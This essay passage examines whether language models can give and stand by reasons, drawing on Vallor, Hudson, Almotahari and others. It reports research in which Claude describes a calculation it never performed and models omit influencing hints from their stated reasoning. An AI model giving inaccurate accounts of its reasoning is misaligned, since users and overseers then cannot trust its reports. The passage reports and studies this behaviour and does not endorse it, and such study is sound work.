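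AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people algebra and statistics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though its gains did not differ significantly from the tutor group's.

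None of these experiments shows a society losing its ability to think, because they followed people for only an hour or a few weeks. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, when an expert stops practicing and gets worse, from never-skilling, when a beginner never gets good. The Turkish students and the programmers were learning something new, so the experiments are evidence of never-skilling. That is also the greater danger to the labor of understanding, which each generation has to take over from the last. Evidence from ordinary life is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer users of a platform practice differently from earlier ones, in a way that fits AI use, but its data cannot show that AI caused the change, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for that part of the argument.

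### When machines test hypotheses

Vallor asked in 2021 what would happen when machines could generate and test new hypotheses. In her lecture, she said that AI models can only mirror "the shapes of the thoughts we've already had". Her praise of AlphaFold is hard to reconcile with that claim. She points out that AlphaFold is not a generative tool like ChatGPT, but it also learned from existing data, and she says it did what might have taken people centuries. So a system can evidently get beyond what people know by extending patterns in what they already know.

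OpenAI's refutation came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so people could be sure that the hypothesis was false before they understood why. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could already be sure that the result was correct, so presumably they wanted to see how it worked. Many earlier results had assumed the hypothesis, and someone now has to work out which of them can be justified on other grounds. This is quite literally repairing the connections that hold a body of knowledge together. But people may not be the ones who do it, since AI systems can presumably simplify proofs too.

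Whether people could still do this would depend on what they had practiced. Shen and Tamkin built their quiz around the skills needed to supervise AI-written code, and the AI users fell furthest behind at finding errors, the skill a supervisor most needs. The study covered only programming, in one short session, so its results may not hold for scientific training as a whole. But if researchers learn their subjects the way the Turkish students did with the ordinary chatbot, machines may produce more results while fewer people can tell which are wrong.

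## Whether language models can give reasons, 2024 to 2026

People who cannot check a machine's result for themselves can still ask the machine why they should believe it. Vallor's two essays on GPT-3 address this only indirectly. She expects someone who understands a position to hold it steady when other people question it, which would normally mean giving reasons. But she doesn't put it that way in either essay, and she doesn't discuss who would answer for what GPT-3 wrote.

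### Sellars's space of reasons

Vallor made the point explicit in *The AI Mirror* (2024), using a phrase from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In 1956 Sellars argued that to call something knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", the practice of justifying, and being able to justify, what one says. A thermometer that always shows the right temperature is still outside this space because it can't justify the reading. Graeff's *The AI Mirror book review* (2025) quotes Vallor's explanation that being in the space means being able to "hear, identify, offer, and evaluate reasons, typically with others". Vallor thinks machine learning is powerful and dangerous because it can solve problems "in a manner that entirely bypasses this space".

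The book also connects this idea to the question Vallor left open in 2021. According to *AI & relationships*, a blog post about the book, she fears that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose practice in moral reasoning. She wants developers to ask whether the thinking a system duplicates is "among the thoughts that we must keep".

In her inaugural lecture that October, Vallor made a stronger claim. She said that a model reaches an answer by a mathematical route that looks nothing like human reasoning, and that when asked for its reasons, it does the same thing again and generates the most plausible-sounding account it can. She called the result a "completely fictional made up path", although she thought it would often come close to a valid argument. This is usually called confabulation, which means giving a plausible account of one's reasons that does not match what produced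 the answer.

Vallor also worries about the people who ask chatbots for answers. A chatbot responds almost at once and seldom indicates uncertainty, so she calls it a "mental space filling machine". Colleagues who work through a problem together may find that someone has framed it badly, or that the most profitable solution is unethical, and an instant answer takes away their chance to discover this. More accurate reasons would not help much, since a good answer can end a discussion as quickly as a bad one. Vallor accepts that designers could build AI tools that ask questions and point out new options, but she thinks companies mostly want to sell tools that save time. She gives no evidence that groups deliberate less when they use chatbots.

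### Hudson's reply

Robert Hudson, a philosopher at the University of Saskatchewan, thinks Sellars's test is easier to pass than Vallor supposes. In *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, Hudson (2025) writes that justifying what one says "sounds distinctively like something LLMs [large language models] can do." He has a point, since a chatbot that says 91 is not a prime number can prove it by adding that 7 times 13 is 91.

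This reply exposes a gap in the lecture. A justification shows why a claim deserves belief, which is different from explaining how somebody came to make it. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it a year later, and the proof doesn't need to include how the guess came about. So a model that invents the story of how it reached an answer may still justify the answer.

Hudson's other example, ELIZA, is much weaker. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program imitated a therapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. Hudson says it gave users an intense experience of being "heard and understood", and asks what more the space of reasons could require. Sellars had said that it requires being able to justify a claim, which ELIZA could not do. A user who asked it why would probably have got another question. The users' experience shows only that they felt understood. Vallor had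 mentioned ELIZA in 2021 for the opposite purpose, as an early program helped by people's habit of assuming that a fluent speaker has a mind.

Even if a model can produce a justification, we can still ask whether its stated reasons match what produced the answer, whether it stands by them, and whether anyone can hold it to account.

### Whether the stated reasons are accurate

The neatest evidence for Vallor's claim comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people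 had written, but had to find its own way to add.

Claude's account misdescribed how it got the answer but still justified it, because anyone who carries the 1 will get 95. A second example from Anthropic is more damaging. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes said it had run a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of one. The calculation was the only reason to believe the answer, so the justification was false as well as the report.

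Other results in the same research count against the lecture. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first represented that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, the answer changed to Sacramento. Claude's steps look very much like the ones a person would take. The researchers also found that, by default, Claude declines to answer unless it recognizes the subject, although Vallor had said a model was unlikely to admit that it didn't know. The prompts were short and simple, and the method captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

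Researchers can also test a model's account of its reasoning without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably made the difference, and an accurate account would mention it. Most of the models tested are reasoning models, which companies train to write out their working before they answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

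Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answers, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5% of cases. Three methods of counting acknowledgments in the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so comparisons with the 2025 figures are rough.

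Using a keyword search, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases the hint appeared only in the working, and in 11.8% it appeared nowhere. Young takes this to mean that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, which is more than a keyword search can show. But the results don't fit Vallor's picture very well either, because the model had often written down what influenced it and then left this out of the answer.

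Reasoning models also complicate her picture. The lecture describes a model that answers first and makes up its reasons afterward, whereas these models write their steps first and can use them to reach the answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating people's step-by-step thinking is itself a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. That seems right when the answer depends on the steps, but it does not always depend on them. Young cites an experiment in which researchers cut short or corrupted Claude models' written steps, and the effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task.

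Vallor would find support in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that models have no access to the process behind their answers, because they produce explanations the same way as any other text. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision the model is supposed to explain. Models' descriptions of their own states seem unreliable too. According to *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), statements such as "I'm uncertain" can change with the wording of a prompt while the state they supposedly describe stays the same.

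Models can learn to describe themselves accurately, at least on narrow tasks. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if it matches the model's behavior and comes from the process it describes. The researchers trained an open model on characters' preferences and compared versions saved at different stages of training. The model learned to act on the preferences long before it could describe them correctly, and the researchers traced the later improvement in its descriptions to differences inside the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to predict how they would have behaved in different circumstances. Researchers still disagree about whether a model has any information about itself that another model could not infer by observing it.

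Vallor was wrong to suggest that a model's account of its reasons is always invented. Her practical advice still holds, because an accurate account and an invented one can read alike, and an ordinary user cannot inspect the model to tell which is which.

### Whether a model stands by its reasons

Consistency tests count how often a model changes its answer under pressure. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, instead asked whether a model takes back what it can no longer defend. He took his standard from Robert Brandom, a philosopher who developed Sellars's idea. For Brandom, someone who asserts something commits to it and to whatever follows from it, and other people keep track of those commitments. If I tell you a restaurant is open, you may ask what entitles me to say so. If we then learn that it closed last year, I lose that entitlement and should withdraw the claim and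 drop any plans I based on it.

Muhammad tested Claude Sonnet in one three-prompt conversation in November 2025. He first asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban and recommended regulation, partly because AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". He then asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that the concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, pointing out that governments regulate social media rather than ban it.

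Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude said this would create "significant tension" with its earlier claims and would make a ban easier to defend, but it never said its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise a position but did not quite revise its own.

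This verdict is harsh, because the studies were hypothetical and a careful person might also answer with the phrase "if the data showed." Claude also didn't have to withdraw its claim about comfort, since something can comfort people tonight and harm them over several years, as alcohol does. Muhammad admits that the test is narrow and the standard strict, and one conversation is little evidence about Claude in general.

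His better argument, which does not depend on the transcript, is about what holds a speaker to a concession. He grants that plenty of people would have answered as Claude did. But a person's friends can remind her next week of what she conceded, and she is then bound by it. He sees nothing comparable that binds Claude. Claude could recall the concession with a persistent memory, but the memory would not bind Claude to it, because it is unclear what a model would lose by ignoring what it had conceded. A person who does so loses other people's trust and may feel ashamed.

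### Whether anyone can hold a model to account

Mahrad Almotahari, a philosopher at Vallor's university, argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) that this missing obligation prevents models from asserting anything. Almotahari holds that cooperative speakers respect each other, in that each takes the other's purpose into account, and that anyone shown this respect owes some in return. If I ask a lost stranger at a station whether she needs help, then tell her I was only curious and walk off, I have treated her badly. But someone who closes the browser while a chatbot is still answering owes it no apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot cannot have been showing respect, since we would otherwise owe it some in return. Without respect it is not a cooperative speaker, so it cannot give its word as people do when they assert something.

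The argument infers what a chatbot can do from how we may treat it, so it is no more convincing than its premise that we owe the chatbot nothing. Almotahari defends that premise by saying that present models cannot suffer the harm that disrespect does to a person. Even if that is true, it isn't obvious why being unable to suffer that harm would prevent a speaker from taking a listener's purpose into account.

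He also accepts that people can learn from a model, perhaps as they might from an animal's signals. He says that very young children do not make assertions in his sense either. Yet young children understand much of what they say. He could answer that a child will normally grow into a cooperative speaker, whereas a model would need something added. But his conclusion about assertion does not settle whether a model understands, and he presents his further argument about understanding as a challenge rather than a proof.

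People also misreport their reasons, which makes it harder still to exclude models. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they had chosen for quality, and almost all of them denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behavior with ordinary theories of why anyone would do such a thing. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 seems to be the same kind of mistake. If shoppers can take part in the space of reasons, an inaccurate self-report is not enough to exclude Claude.

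Vallor had accepted much of this four months before her lecture. In *Find the Gap* (2024), she and the philosopher Tillmann Vierkant write that people's stated reasons "may often be confabulated" and that ChatGPT does something similar when users challenge its mistakes. They conclude that accurate self-knowledge cannot be what makes people responsible, and they see responsibility as a skill that people maintain through others' reactions. Blame and indignation are useful, on their view, because they can make someone act better next time, even if that person never learns why they went wrong.

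Vallor and Vierkant's main example is a doctor who misses a diagnosis, leaving a patient permanently disabled, and who honestly cannot say why. She must still answer to the patient. She may owe an apology or a remedy instead of an explanation, and the patient's distress may make her more careful with the next case. If the patient had instead sent the test results to an automated system that made the same mistake, the machine could not feel the patient's reproach. The engineers, data scientists and medical evaluators behind it would never have met the patient, and none of them would clearly be the person who must answer. Vallor and Vierkant call this a "vulnerability gap".

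In one of their variations, a single doctor invented, built and deployed the system, and she would have to answer for its mistake even if she had no idea how it happened. This shows that the gap is not really about machines. They find the same gap in large organizations, such as an airline whose desk agent has to face stranded passengers but has no power to rebook them. In a passage from the book that Hudson quotes, Vallor calls opaque AI a "virtually bulletproof accountability shield" for people in power. A fluent chatbot might make the shield more effective, since a customer who receives a polite list of reasons may not notice that nobody has taken responsibility for the decision.

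This is a good answer to the objection about human confabulation, but it changes the subject from understanding to responsibility. A person who feels no shame and is unmoved by reproach may still understand an argument. Vallor and Vierkant do say that a machine could not maintain the skill of responsible action because it "neither understands norms nor the reasons behind social feedback", but that assumes what Vallor's essays on GPT-3 set out to show.
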